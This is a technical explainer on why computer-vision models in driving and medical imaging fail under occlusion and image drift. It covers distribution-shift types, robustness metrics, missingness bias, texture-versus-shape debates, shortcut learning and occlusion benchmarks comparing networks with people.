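# How occlusion and image drift cause computer-vision failures in driving and medicine

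## What occlusion and image drift are, and how robustness is measured

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images. Cars with automated driving functions use it to find pedestrians, vehicles and lane markings in camera images, and hospitals use it to look for tumours or pneumonia in scans. Most current systems are neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers that developers tune on a large set of images with known correct answers. Occlusion and image drift are two common reasons why these systems fail after doing well in testing. Occlusion occurs when something in front of an object hides part of it from the camera, such as a parked van covering the lower half of a pedestrian. Image drift is a change over time in the images a system receives in use, for example because winter comes, a hospital buys a new scanner or its patients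 are older on average. In both cases, the system may receive images of a kind that was rare or absent among those it was tuned on, and its error rate can rise even though nobody has changed it.

### What a vision model outputs

An image classifier returns one answer for a whole image, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", with a confidence score between 0 and 1. An object detector also locates objects, and *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) notes that it can return up to hundreds of detections per image. Each detection has a class (such as "cyclist"), a rectangular box and its own confidence score. Evaluators judge a box's position by its intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025)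 describes this as a standard measure. If two boxes of equal size overlap by half, their intersection over union is one third, which is below the 0.5 commonly required for a correct detection.

The system attaches a number, called a confidence score, to each output. It acts only on outputs that score above a threshold developers pick. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but discards more real objects.

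*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) defines a detector as calibrated if predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. Nothing in the construction of a network guarantees this. According to the survey, calibration often breaks down when the images change, so wrong detections may get high scores or correct ones low scores. In the experiments of *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), older image classifiers became less well calibrated under shift, while newer ones held up much better. Part of the reason is that the newer models start out underconfident on ordinary images, and shift raises confidence relative to accuracy, so the two errors partly cancel. They may not cancel as well under a shift of a different size.

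Thresholds can also become unreliable when images shift. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two experiments in which researchers set a detector's thresholds on ordinary validation images and kept them for shifted ones. In one, the training and test images came from different driving collections, and the detector erred mostly by missing objects. In the other, recalibration improved the scores on artificially fogged street scenes, but the fog still made the bounding boxes less accurate. Neither procedure guarantees a particular miss rate in fog.

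### Why test accuracy holds only for similar images

Developers usually divide one collection of images into a training set and a test set. Accuracy on the test set is the share of images that the model gets right, and it estimates how the model will do on further images from the same source. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error of this estimate is only 0.3 percentage points. But that figure applies only to images from the same distribution, and it puts no bound on how much accuracy could change with a different camera or in a different city. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that test performance often does not carry over to the clinic.

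Even a small change in the source of images can lower a model's accuracy considerably. ImageNet is a large public collection of labelled photographs, and ImageNetV2 is a second test set that other researchers assembled to reproduce the first. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that most ImageNet models of that time lost 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people scored about equally well on both sets, which is evidence that the new photographs were not simply harder.

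### Occlusion by chance, occlusion by design, and drift

Natural occlusion occurs when an object such as a lamp post, a hedge or a surgical instrument happens to be in the way. The relevant measure is the model's average performance over the positions in which such objects turn up. In adversarial occlusion, somebody chooses the position or pattern of the occlusion to make the model fail. Average performance is of little use here, because the attacker needs only one weak spot.

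Failure rates under natural occlusion and under attack can differ widely. Suppose that a small cover defeats a stop-sign detector in 2 of 100 possible positions on the sign. A wet leaf that lands at random causes a failure 2% of the time, but an attacker who has found one of the two positions succeeds every time. A detector that does well on average under natural occlusion may therefore still be vulnerable to attack, and a successful attack does not show how often leaves and lamp posts cause failures.

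Image drift can occur even when nothing blocks the object. It may alter every pixel slightly, and it tends to last longer than occlusion. A van hides a pedestrian for a second or two, while a new scanner setting affects every patient from that day on. The two can overlap, as when snow sticks to a lens. The snow is occlusion because it covers part of each frame, and it is also drift because it arrives with the season.

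### Covariate, label and concept shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Statisticians sort it into three main forms by what happens to three quantities. If X is the image and Y is its correct label, P(X) is how often each kind of image appears, P(Y) is how common each label is, and P(Y|X) is how likely each label is for a given image.

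In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Fog is the usual driving example, because it turns the images grey and lowers their contrast without changing which objects are pedestrians. A medical example comes from *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), a review by an expert group that the UK medicines regulator hosted. A software update to mammography equipment altered the brightness values in the images, and the share of women whom the AI system marked for recall tripled, although the system itself had not changed. Castro and colleagues would call this acquisition shift, a narrower category, because they treat an image as an imperfect measurement of the patient's anatomy and the update changed only the measurement.

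Label shift is a change in P(Y) while each class keeps its usual appearance, that is, while P(X|Y) holds. A driving illustration would be a pedestrian detector from city streets at work on a motorway, where pedestrians look as they always did but hardly ever appear. One might expect P(Y|X) to hold as well. It does not, as the comparison of shift types in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) makes plain, and Bayes' rule explains why:

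P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) × P(Y) / P(X)

If a shadow is ten times as common in malignant breast masses as in benign ones, a mass with that shadow has a 91% chance of being malignant when half of all masses are malignant. The chance falls to 9% for a mass with the same shadow when only one mass in a hundred is malignant.

The share of malignant cases can vary this much between real collections. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases from Duke University were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 from Emory University and 447 of 449 in a collection from the company iCAD. The models performed worse outside Duke. It is hard to say how much of the loss came from prevalence, because the patients also differed in age and, at Emory, in racial composition.

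Concept shift changes P(Y|X) directly, because the rule for what counts as the correct label has changed. If a carmaker reclassifies electric-scooter riders from pedestrians to cyclists, for example, the same picture has a different correct label. Castro and colleagues give the medical example of an international project whose centres use slightly different grading scales, or employ trainees in one place and senior radiologists in another. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* rates concept shift as the hardest type of shift, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between images and labels.

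This scheme can be difficult to apply. Rotalinti and colleagues classify a change in a model's decision threshold as concept drift, which seems inconsistent with their own formula, because a new threshold does not change the relation between images and true labels. They also stress that a drop in performance is not enough to identify which kind of shift has occurred. Several kinds may occur together, and Rotalinti and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to determine how much each contributes to the drop.

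### Change over time and change of place

Researchers define "drift" differently. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, use it only for differences between data from the same setting at different times, and treat performance at other locations as a separate question of generalisation. Rotalinti and colleagues use the word for both, while *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* distinguishes "temporal drift" from "setting drift". The narrow definition is more practical because the two problems call for different work. A hospital can test a model on its own past images before using it, and will usually do so once, but that test cannot cover a software update a year later, so somebody has to keep monitoring the model.

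The speed of the change also matters. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest that abrupt drift happens over days or weeks, while gradual drift, such as the ageing of a population, takes perhaps five to ten years.

Moving a model to a new site tends to change several things at once. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate-cancer model trained on scans from a powerful research scanner, mostly of younger men, and then used in clinics with weaker scanners and older patients. Both anatomy and image quality differ from the training data. If the training set mixes the two kinds of scan, the model may even learn to predict cancer from image quality.

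### The robustness gap and its trap

The simplest measure of robustness is the robustness gap, accuracy on ordinary test images minus accuracy on occluded or shifted ones. A small gap sounds like a virtue, but consider two invented models:

| | Ordinary images | Hard images | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Model B | 75% | 65% | 10 points |

Model B has half the gap of model A, but it makes 350 errors on 1,000 hard images, while model A makes 300. Model A is therefore the better choice for bad conditions, at least if all errors are equally serious. *Leaving Reality to Imagination* (2023), which uses the same difference with the sign reversed, warns that a classifier may close the gap while its accuracies fall.

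Taori and colleagues nevertheless have a reason to call a model like B the more robust. Their own example is a pair in which one model falls from 80% to 75% and the other from 90% to 76%. Accuracy on ordinary images, they argue, confuses the comparison, because better models tend to do better everywhere. So they collected 204 ImageNet models, plotted shifted accuracy against ordinary accuracy, and fitted a trend to the models without any special robustness training. Effective robustness is the distance above that trend:

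effective robustness = shifted accuracy − shifted accuracy expected from the trend

If ordinary models that score 90% on standard images typically scored 72% on the hard images, and those that score 75% typically scored 55%, then model A, with 70% on the hard images, would be 2 points below expectation, and model B, with 65%, would be 10 points above it. The methods B's developers used are worth studying, but B is still the worse choice for driving because it is less accurate than A on the hard images.

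For this reason Taori and colleagues add relative robustness, which measures how much a technique changes a model's accuracy on shifted data. Their results include an example of the trap. They scored models on the worst frame in a short stretch of video. On one of two video sets, networks trained against tiny malicious pixel changes averaged 6.7 points above the trend. But among ResNet50 networks, a common design, this training lowered accuracy on those same frames by an average of 8.5 points.

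The trend is an empirical regularity and does not hold everywhere. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) notes that it may fail for some artificial corruptions and some shifts in the wild, and that ordinary and shifted accuracy are sometimes even inversely correlated. Where the trend fails, effective robustness has no sound baseline, so it is safest to have both accuracies as well as the gap.

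### Sensitivity, false alarms and AUROC

Accuracy treats all errors alike, which rarely suits medicine or driving. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a system catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. If 100 of 1,000 scans show disease, a model with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% flags 90 sick patients and 90 healthy ones, so half of its alarms are correct. Under label shift, the disease might become rarer, with only 10 cases in 1,000 scans. The two rates stay the same, but the model now produces 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

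Both rates depend on the threshold, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it can stay the same through a change that users would notice at once. If a scanner update adds 0.1 to every score, the AUROC doesn't change, but with a threshold of 0.5, every healthy patient who used to score between 0.4 and 0.5 now sets off a false alarm. A steady AUROC is also poor evidence that the input images haven't changed. In chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system, Kore and colleagues found that the AUROC stayed almost flat through the first wave of COVID-19, while a drift detector (a statistical comparison of recent images with earlier ones) detected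 the change in the images.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Controlled tests are the best way to isolate a cause. A researcher tests a model on the same images with and without a grey box or artificial fog, so any difference in accuracy must come from the box or the fog. But the result may not carry over to real streets. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes was at most a weak guide to robustness on the natural shifts they tried. Analysis of a network's inner workings can suggest why a hidden patch alters the output. Attack experiments prove that a failure is possible but don't measure how common it is. Tests of driving systems on tracks or in simulators can include braking as well as perception, but usually in a limited set of scenes. Retrospective studies of medical models use real patients' images, but scanner, population and prevalence often change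 together, which makes it hard to tell which one affected accuracy. Experiments with monitors test whether a warning would have come, but only for the failures that the experimenters thought to include.

Field reports record consequences such as crashes and missed tumours, but they lack the denominator needed to calculate a failure rate. Under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, collects reports of crashes that involve automated driving and driver-assistance systems, but companies need not state how many vehicles they operate or how far these travel. If one company reports thirty crashes and another reports ten, the first may be three times as dangerous, or it may have driven ten times as far and be much safer. The counts also depend on record-keeping, because a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data learns of more crashes than one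 that relies on customer complaints.

Medical device reports have the same defect. *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the US Food and Drug Administration's guide to its public collection of these reports, lists under-reporting, unverified causes and unknown frequency of device use among the limits of the data. It warns readers not to use the reports to compare devices or to judge whether a problem has become more frequent over time. Someone looking for image drift would most want to know about that change in frequency.

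## Analysis of the mechanisms: why hidden or changed pixels alter a prediction

A neural network turns an image into one score per class through a long series of multiplications and additions, then returns the class with the highest score. A hidden or altered region causes an error only if it changes the scores enough to put a wrong class on top. It can do this by removing evidence for the right class or by adding misleading evidence. A parked van can do both, since it covers a pedestrian's legs and its wheels and windows raise the score for "vehicle". *OASIC* (Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt, 2026) attributes failures under occlusion to the same two causes, lost information and distracting patterns. Drift can also remove or add evidence. Fog removes fine detail, while a new scanner may add grain that resembles the texture of diseased tissue.

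### How harmless changes combine

A hypothetical pedestrian classifier computes a single score s, which is positive for "pedestrian" and negative for "no pedestrian", and converts it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s). In an ordinary image, the pedestrian adds 3 to the score and the familiar street in the background adds 1.

| Image | Pedestrian | Background | Occluder | Score | Probability of "pedestrian" |
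|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +3 | +1 | 0 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Half the pedestrian hidden | +1.5 | +1 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Changed background | +3 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Half hidden, changed background | +1.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Half hidden, changed background, misleading occluder | +1.5 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.38 |

Only the last image produces an error. The misleading occluder would not cause one on the familiar street, where the half-hidden pedestrian would still score 1.5 (0.82). A developer who tested occlusion in one experiment and backgrounds in another would therefore find no failures. Real networks do more than add three numbers, because the effect of one region can depend on what surrounds it. But any classifier whose correct answers have a limited margin can fail when changes are combined, even if none of them would cause an error alone.

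### Why a blank patch still counts as evidence

To measure the effect of missing evidence alone, experimenters often paint part of an image black or grey. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, tested whether such patches are neutral. They blacked out squares of 16 × 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and gave the results to ResNet-50. When half of each image was covered, the network's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a photograph with scattered black squares slightly resembles.

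The network's answers also changed quickly when the researchers removed the least important squares first. Lost information probably doesn't explain this, because those squares held little information about the object. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the new answers were mostly unrelated to the original one. Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias.

A blank patch can also help a model reach the right answer. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) gives the examples of obelisks and sunglasses, which may be close in colour to the mask. If the mask follows the object's outline, the mask's shape reveals the class. A test with blank patches may therefore overstate or understate the harm from missing evidence, depending on the mask.

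Missingness bias arises partly because the model is unfamiliar with images that have missing regions. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the squares removed at random, its predictions changed far less often under the same test. This retraining works for black squares because developers know in advance what the occluder will look like. Leaves and rubble are harder to anticipate, and in experiments by Gijzen and colleagues they degraded performance more than grey areas did.

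### How convolution and self-attention treat an occluder

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights, often 3 × 3, across the image. At each position, a 3 × 3 grid multiplies nine neighbouring values by its nine weights and adds the products. At the edge of an occluder, some of these values come from the object and some from whatever covers it, so the sum contains both. The next layer combines neighbouring sums, which spreads the mixture further. After two 3 × 3 layers, each value depends on 5 × 5 pixels, and after ten, on 21 × 21. At the end, ResNet-50 averages its features over all positions in the image, including those the occluder affects.

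A convolution applies the same weights to every image (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021, *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*). A plain convolution therefore cannot give a region less weight when a branch covers it. An engineer cannot leave the region out either, because the sliding grid needs a value at every position.

A vision transformer works differently. It cuts the image into patches, typically 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Its self-attention layers then update every token with a weighted average over all tokens:

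update of token i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

Here vⱼ is the content that token j passes on, and qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of d numbers that the network computes from tokens i and j. The weight aᵢⱼ is large when the two lists match well. Because the weights depend on the image, training can produce a network that gives an occluded patch very little weight.

Suppose three visible patches each contribute +2 for the right class and an occluder contributes −6. A plain average over the four gives 0. If attention assigns a weight of 0.32 to each visible patch and 0.04 to the occluder, the result is 1.68 because the weighting removes most of the occluder's influence.

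Naseer and colleagues blacked out a random half of each image's patches and compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size. DeiT-S still classified 70% of the images correctly, while ResNet-50 classified only 0.1% correctly, the rate expected from random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In another transformer, DeiT-B, the early layers spread their attention over the whole image, while later ones concentrated on the visible patches. With half the patches removed, the correlation between a network's final features for the occluded image and those for the complete image was 0.77 for DeiT-B and 0.13 for ResNet-50.

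Attention has a smaller advantage under ordinary occlusion than these figures suggest. The black squares lined up exactly with the transformer's patches, so no token contained both object and occluder. A real branch crosses patch boundaries, so some tokens contain both. Training also matters, since Jain and colleagues' retrained ResNet-50 handled black squares much better than the standard one.

In their transformer experiments, Jain and colleagues deleted the tokens of the removed regions, which largely eliminated missingness bias without retraining. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows examples of masked images that transformers classify correctly after the deletion, while ResNet-50 assigns them to plausible but wrong classes. Deletion is useful for analysis, but in a car another component would first have to find the patches to delete.

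Attention can also increase the influence of an occluder. Gijzen and colleagues studied a classifier of car models built on DINOv2, a large transformer trained without labels. Under grey occlusion, the classifier's attention stayed mostly on the visible parts of the car. Under vegetation and rubble, it often moved to the occluder. The evidence is a set of example images, which do not show how often this happens. The shift is still plausible, because attention computes its weights from content and can give a high weight to anything with strong features, including leaves.

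### The dispute over texture bias

The damage from a given change also depends on which features a network uses. Blur removes fine texture but leaves an object's outline roughly intact, while a fence breaks up the outline and leaves texture visible between the bars. For several years the standard view was that convolutional networks rely mainly on texture. This view goes back to *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), which tested people and networks on 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time and ResNet-50 only 22%.

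The researchers suspected that the training images were responsible, since texture alone is often enough to classify ImageNet images. A network that could use only areas of 9 × 9 pixels still had the right class among its first five guesses for 70% of images. They then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. The restricted network, trained and tested on these pictures, reached only 10%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them chose the shape in 81% of its decisions on images with conflicting shape and texture, so the same architecture can learn to rely on either. It also withstood almost all the distortions in the study better than a ResNet-50 trained on the original images, although it was more sensitive to blur.

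Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that such a conflict shows which cue wins when two disagree, not which cue a network needs for ordinary pictures. They instead removed one cue at a time. When they smoothed away the texture, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut the images into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. They concluded that the network depends mainly on local shape. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern procedure kept 62% in the shuffling test, so this dependence is not a fixed property of the architecture either.

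But shuffling creates new edges where the pieces meet, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that these edges may affect the models. Some of the loss they attribute to missing shape may therefore occur because the edges mislead the models, as the black squares did.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, raise a further objection: the two treatments may remove different amounts of useful information. To compare them fairly, they describe every image by a fixed set of hand-designed features and calculate how far apart the categories lie relative to the spread within each category. If J is this ratio, then

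degradation = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

For example, a treatment that lowers J from 2 to 1 has a degradation of 0.5. At equal degradation, all five convolutional networks in the study lost more accuracy from blur than from warped shapes, which again suggests that they rely on texture.

The measure may be unreliable, since it fits up to 512 components to only 800 images and can make the original categories look more separable than they are. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the shuffling with smooth warping. At one representative pair of settings, before any matching for degradation, the five networks kept less accuracy on average under blur (68%) than under warping (72%). The switch from shuffling to warping may therefore explain part of the disagreement with Burgert and colleagues.

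Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, find that many of the original conflict images are hard to recognise. Their participants' agreement on the textures scored only 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The usual measure, shape share, also does not show how well a network uses either cue. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has a shape share of 80%, the same as one that recognises 80% of the shapes and 20% of the textures.

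Kim and colleagues made new images that present shape and texture separately, and scored each network by how highly it ranked the correct class among all classes. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture share of 0.49 on these images, compared with 0.77 on the earlier ones. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP (a family of models trained on captioned images) both favoured shape. Among ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways, the more accurate ones tended to use both cues better.

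In all of these studies, training strongly affects which cue matters more to a convolutional network. The answer also changes with the images and the method of removing a cue, so the studies do not establish which one matters more overall. An engineer cannot infer from the architecture alone that a network will still predict correctly when fog or a fence obscures the scene, and has to test the trained model.

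The effect of an image change also depends on the application. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on five collections of medical images, and removing colour substantially reduced performance on most of them. The chest X-rays were an exception because they contain no colour. A change in staining could therefore be more dangerous than a change that affects shape for a model that analyses tissue slides.

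### Why training produces shortcuts

Networks can also learn to use features that, unlike texture, are not properties of the object, such as the background. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that work on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. Their best-known example is a network that recognises cows on grass but misses a cow on a beach.

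"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than chance once the positions changed, because it had learned to classify the objects by location. At least three rules fit the training pictures: shape, location and the number of white pixels, as moons were smaller than stars. No test set with the same arrangement could have shown which rule the network was using.

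The usual training procedure explains why such rules emerge. Suppose that a simple classifier adds up features x, each multiplied by a weight w, and turns the sum into a probability p. The label y is 1 for "cow" and 0 for "no cow". With cross-entropy, the standard measure of error in training, each image changes a weight by an amount proportional to

(y − p) × x

In this formula, x may stand for the outline of a cow or for green pixels at the bottom of the image. If most photographs of cows show grass and most others do not, the weight for green pixels grows just as the weight for the outline does. Once the classifier gives a photograph of a cow a probability of 0.98, the factor (y − p) has shrunk from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.02. If the classifier reached that probability mainly by relying on the grass, further training on the photograph does little to improve the weight for the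 outline. Geirhos and colleagues likewise argue that cross-entropy encourages deep networks to stop learning once a simple predictor is available.

Occlusion makes a model more dependent on its shortcuts. In the invented pedestrian classifier, the street contributes 25% of the score when the whole pedestrian is visible (1 out of 4) and 40% when half is hidden (1 out of 2.5). If the occluder hid the whole pedestrian and added nothing to the score, the street alone would still give a score of 1, which is a probability of 0.73 for "pedestrian". Real networks may similarly label a green, hilly landscape with no animals as a "herd of grazing sheep".

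A shortcut, such as recognising a cow by the grass around it, can hide the effect of occlusion as long as the background stays familiar. The weakness appears when the background changes too, or when a model that learned to rely on a hospital's distinctive X-ray markings receives images from that hospital. Larger datasets do not necessarily help, because they usually also show cows on grass.

### Why a wrong answer can come with high confidence

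Classifiers with several classes convert their scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If zₖ is the score for class k, the probability is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax turns a model's scores into probabilities that always add up to 1 over the classes that the developers provided, even when the image belongs to none of them. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. With two classes, scores of 10 and 6 give the first class a probability of 0.98, and so do scores of −10 and −14, because the gap is 4 in both cases. The second pair might come from an unfamiliar object that matches neither class, but the probability doesn't reflect how low both scores are.

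Unfamiliar images can also widen the gap between two scores. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, so the scores change in straight-line segments as the input changes. Far from the training images, the last segment continues indefinitely, and the gap usually grows with distance. If the gap grows from 4 to 8, the probability rises from 0.98 to 0.9997, although the image has become less like anything in the training set. Geirhos and colleagues mention ReLU units as a source of unwarranted confidence and describe abstract patterns that standard networks classify as "guitar" with high certainty.

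Misleading evidence is harder than missing evidence for a confidence monitor to detect. Missing evidence by itself tends to pull the score towards zero, where confidence is low, unless the background keeps the score away from zero. In the last row of the table, which includes misleading evidence, the classifier gives "no pedestrian" a probability of only 0.62, so a cautious threshold might catch the error. If the occluder contributed −5 instead of −1, the score would be −4.5 and that probability would rise to 0.99.

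Softmax allows high-confidence errors on unfamiliar images but does not make them inevitable. How often they occur varies between models, as the contrast between older and newer classifiers in *Beyond Overconfidence* suggests.

### A limit on the error in a new setting

Learning theory offers a general account of how much a change of setting can cost. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper bound for problems with two classes:

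error_new(h) ≤ error_old(h) + ½ d(old, new) + λ

Here h is the model in question, and it belongs to a set H of possible models, such as all the networks that one architecture can produce. The terms have the following meanings:

- error_old(h) is the probability that h misclassifies an image from the setting in which it was trained, and error_new(h) is the same probability in the new setting.
- d(old, new) measures how different the images are. For any two models in H, one can find out how often they disagree on old images and how often on new ones. The term ½ d is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of models.
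- λ is the lowest sum of old error and new error that any single model in H can achieve.

If the old error is 5%, half the distance is 10% and λ is 3%, the error in the new setting is at most 18% and may be much lower. The bound is often useless for large networks because they can represent so many rules that some pair will disagree rarely on the old images and almost always on the new ones, which pushes ½ d towards 100%.

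A hospital or carmaker can estimate a model's error in the old setting from its labelled test set. It can approximate the distance between the old and new settings with unlabelled images from both, because checking whether two models' predictions differ doesn't require the true label. But estimating λ requires correct labels from the new setting, because λ includes an error rate there.

Unlabelled images cannot replace labelled ones, because they don't show when the labels change, as when electric-scooter riders are reclassified. Suppose a carmaker labels every image as either "pedestrian" or "cyclist", and the 10% that show scooter riders switch from one label to the other. The images stay the same, so the distance between the old and new sets is zero, and someone who saw only the images could not detect the change. Yet every model must be wrong about each scooter rider under either the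 old labels or the new ones, so λ, the lowest combined error that one model can have on both sets, is at least 10%.

λ also includes errors that no model could avoid. Imagine that in 20% of images, leaves hide everything except a piece of dark cloth, which is equally likely to belong to a pedestrian or to a tarpaulin. Even an ideal observer would be wrong in half of these cases, or 10% of all images. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, build this limit into their definition of robustness. They count a model as robust if its accuracy does not fall much faster under occlusion than that of an optimal model.

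Since nobody can measure the optimal model's accuracy, researchers use human accuracy as an estimate. It is not a strict ceiling, because people make careless mistakes and a network may be able to use faint details that they overlook, but it helps in judging how much of a network's accuracy loss is avoidable. If a network loses 30 percentage points on images where people lose 5, it is probably failing to use evidence that is still visible. If people lose 28 points on the same images, most of the evidence may be gone.

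## Controlled occlusion tests: how much accuracy is lost, and how people compare

To estimate how much of the accuracy lost to occlusion is avoidable, Kassaw and colleagues gave the same occluded pictures to neural networks and to people. Their dataset, Image Recognition Under Occlusion (IRUO), contains about 88,000 pictures of objects from 23 classes, including cats, parrots and airplanes. They cropped these from videos in which every object already had an occlusion label. At level 0 the object is fully visible, at level 1 up to half of it is hidden, and at level 2 more than half is hidden. They tested 14 combinations of network and training method. All the networks had already been trained on ImageNet, and the researchers trained them further on only the fully visible IRUO objects.

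### People and models on the same pictures

Twenty people each classified 200 pictures from a set of 552, with eight for every class at every level. The researchers left out blurred and very small pictures to measure the effect of occlusion alone. They also removed two participants who did consistently worse than others on the same pictures.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Loss from level 0 to 2 |
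|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompositionalNet | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% | 23.9 points |
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% | 20.1 points |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% | 17.4 points |
| Swin-B with Mixup | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% | 16.8 points |
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% | 14.7 points |

VGG-16 is an older convolutional network, Swin-B is a transformer, and Mixup is a training method that blends pairs of images. People also lost almost 15 points, so most of Swin-B's loss was probably due to information missing from the pictures. At level 2, Swin-B was 2.8 points behind people and VGG-16 was 24.6 points behind. Each level has only 184 pictures, so Swin-B's accuracy at level 2 has a standard error of about 3 points, and its 2.8-point gap is weak evidence that people are better at this task.

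An earlier study, *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2019), found a much wider gap between people and networks. The researchers pasted two to four unrelated objects, such as animals and furniture, over each of 500 vehicles, hiding 60% to 80% of the vehicle in most pictures. People scored 93.3%. VGG16, the best of three standard convolutional networks, scored 62.6%, down from 94.7% on the same vehicles without the pasted objects.

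The human figure is probably too high because the researchers excluded 5,359 of the 24,700 answers for matching none of the five categories or more than one. Participants could type any name and didn't know there were only five categories. If all the excluded answers had counted as wrong, people would have scored about 73%, still higher than VGG16, which had the advantage of choosing among only five answers.

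In IRUO, excluding blurred and small pictures made a large difference. On the full test set of about 26,400 pictures, Swin-B with Mixup scored 89.4% at level 0 (no occlusion) and 59.7% at level 2 (heavy occlusion). On the smaller, clearer set, its accuracy was 4.6 points higher at level 0 and 17.5 points higher at level 2. One would expect this pattern if blur and occlusion each use up part of a limited margin, as in the invented pedestrian classifier. However, the smaller set also has equal numbers of pictures from each class, which may explain part of the difference.

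### Better models lose about as many points

On the full test set, all 14 combinations lost 29 to 35 points from level 0 to level 2. A model's accuracy on visible objects therefore predicted its accuracy on occluded ones quite well, and none of the models had much of what Taori and colleagues call effective robustness. Kassaw and colleagues conclude that developers can improve accuracy under occlusion by improving accuracy in general, but they warn that the pattern may not hold for other models or data.

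The advantage of transformers was far smaller with real occluders than Naseer and colleagues found with black squares. With real occluders at level 2, the transformer DeiT-B scored 57.4% and ResNet-50 scored 46.8%, a lead of 10.6 points. DeiT-B was already 6.9 points ahead when nothing covered the object.

Level 2 uses different pictures from level 0, often of other objects in other videos, rather than the same pictures with something placed in front. Crowded scenes may be harder for reasons besides occlusion, so some of the loss of about 30 points may come from such differences. The human scores are a partial check, since people saw the same pictures.

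### Models and training methods designed for occlusion

CompositionalNet was designed to recognize partly hidden objects. It groups the internal features of a convolutional network into clusters that resemble object parts, and assigns each feature to the object or to an occluder. It had outperformed ordinary convolutional networks in earlier tests on vehicles, but on the full IRUO test set it came last at every level of real occlusion, 11 points behind VGG-16 at level 2.

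Kassaw and colleagues suspect that IRUO's greater variety is responsible. The part-based model that Zhu and colleagues built for their five vehicle types is consistent with this explanation. It detects parts such as wheels and licence plates, then checks whether their positions fit a bus or a bicycle. It scored 67.0% under extreme occlusion, 4.4 points above VGG16. Checking the positions of parts may be less useful for IRUO's many animals, because a cat can curl up, whereas vehicles have rigid parts in predictable places.

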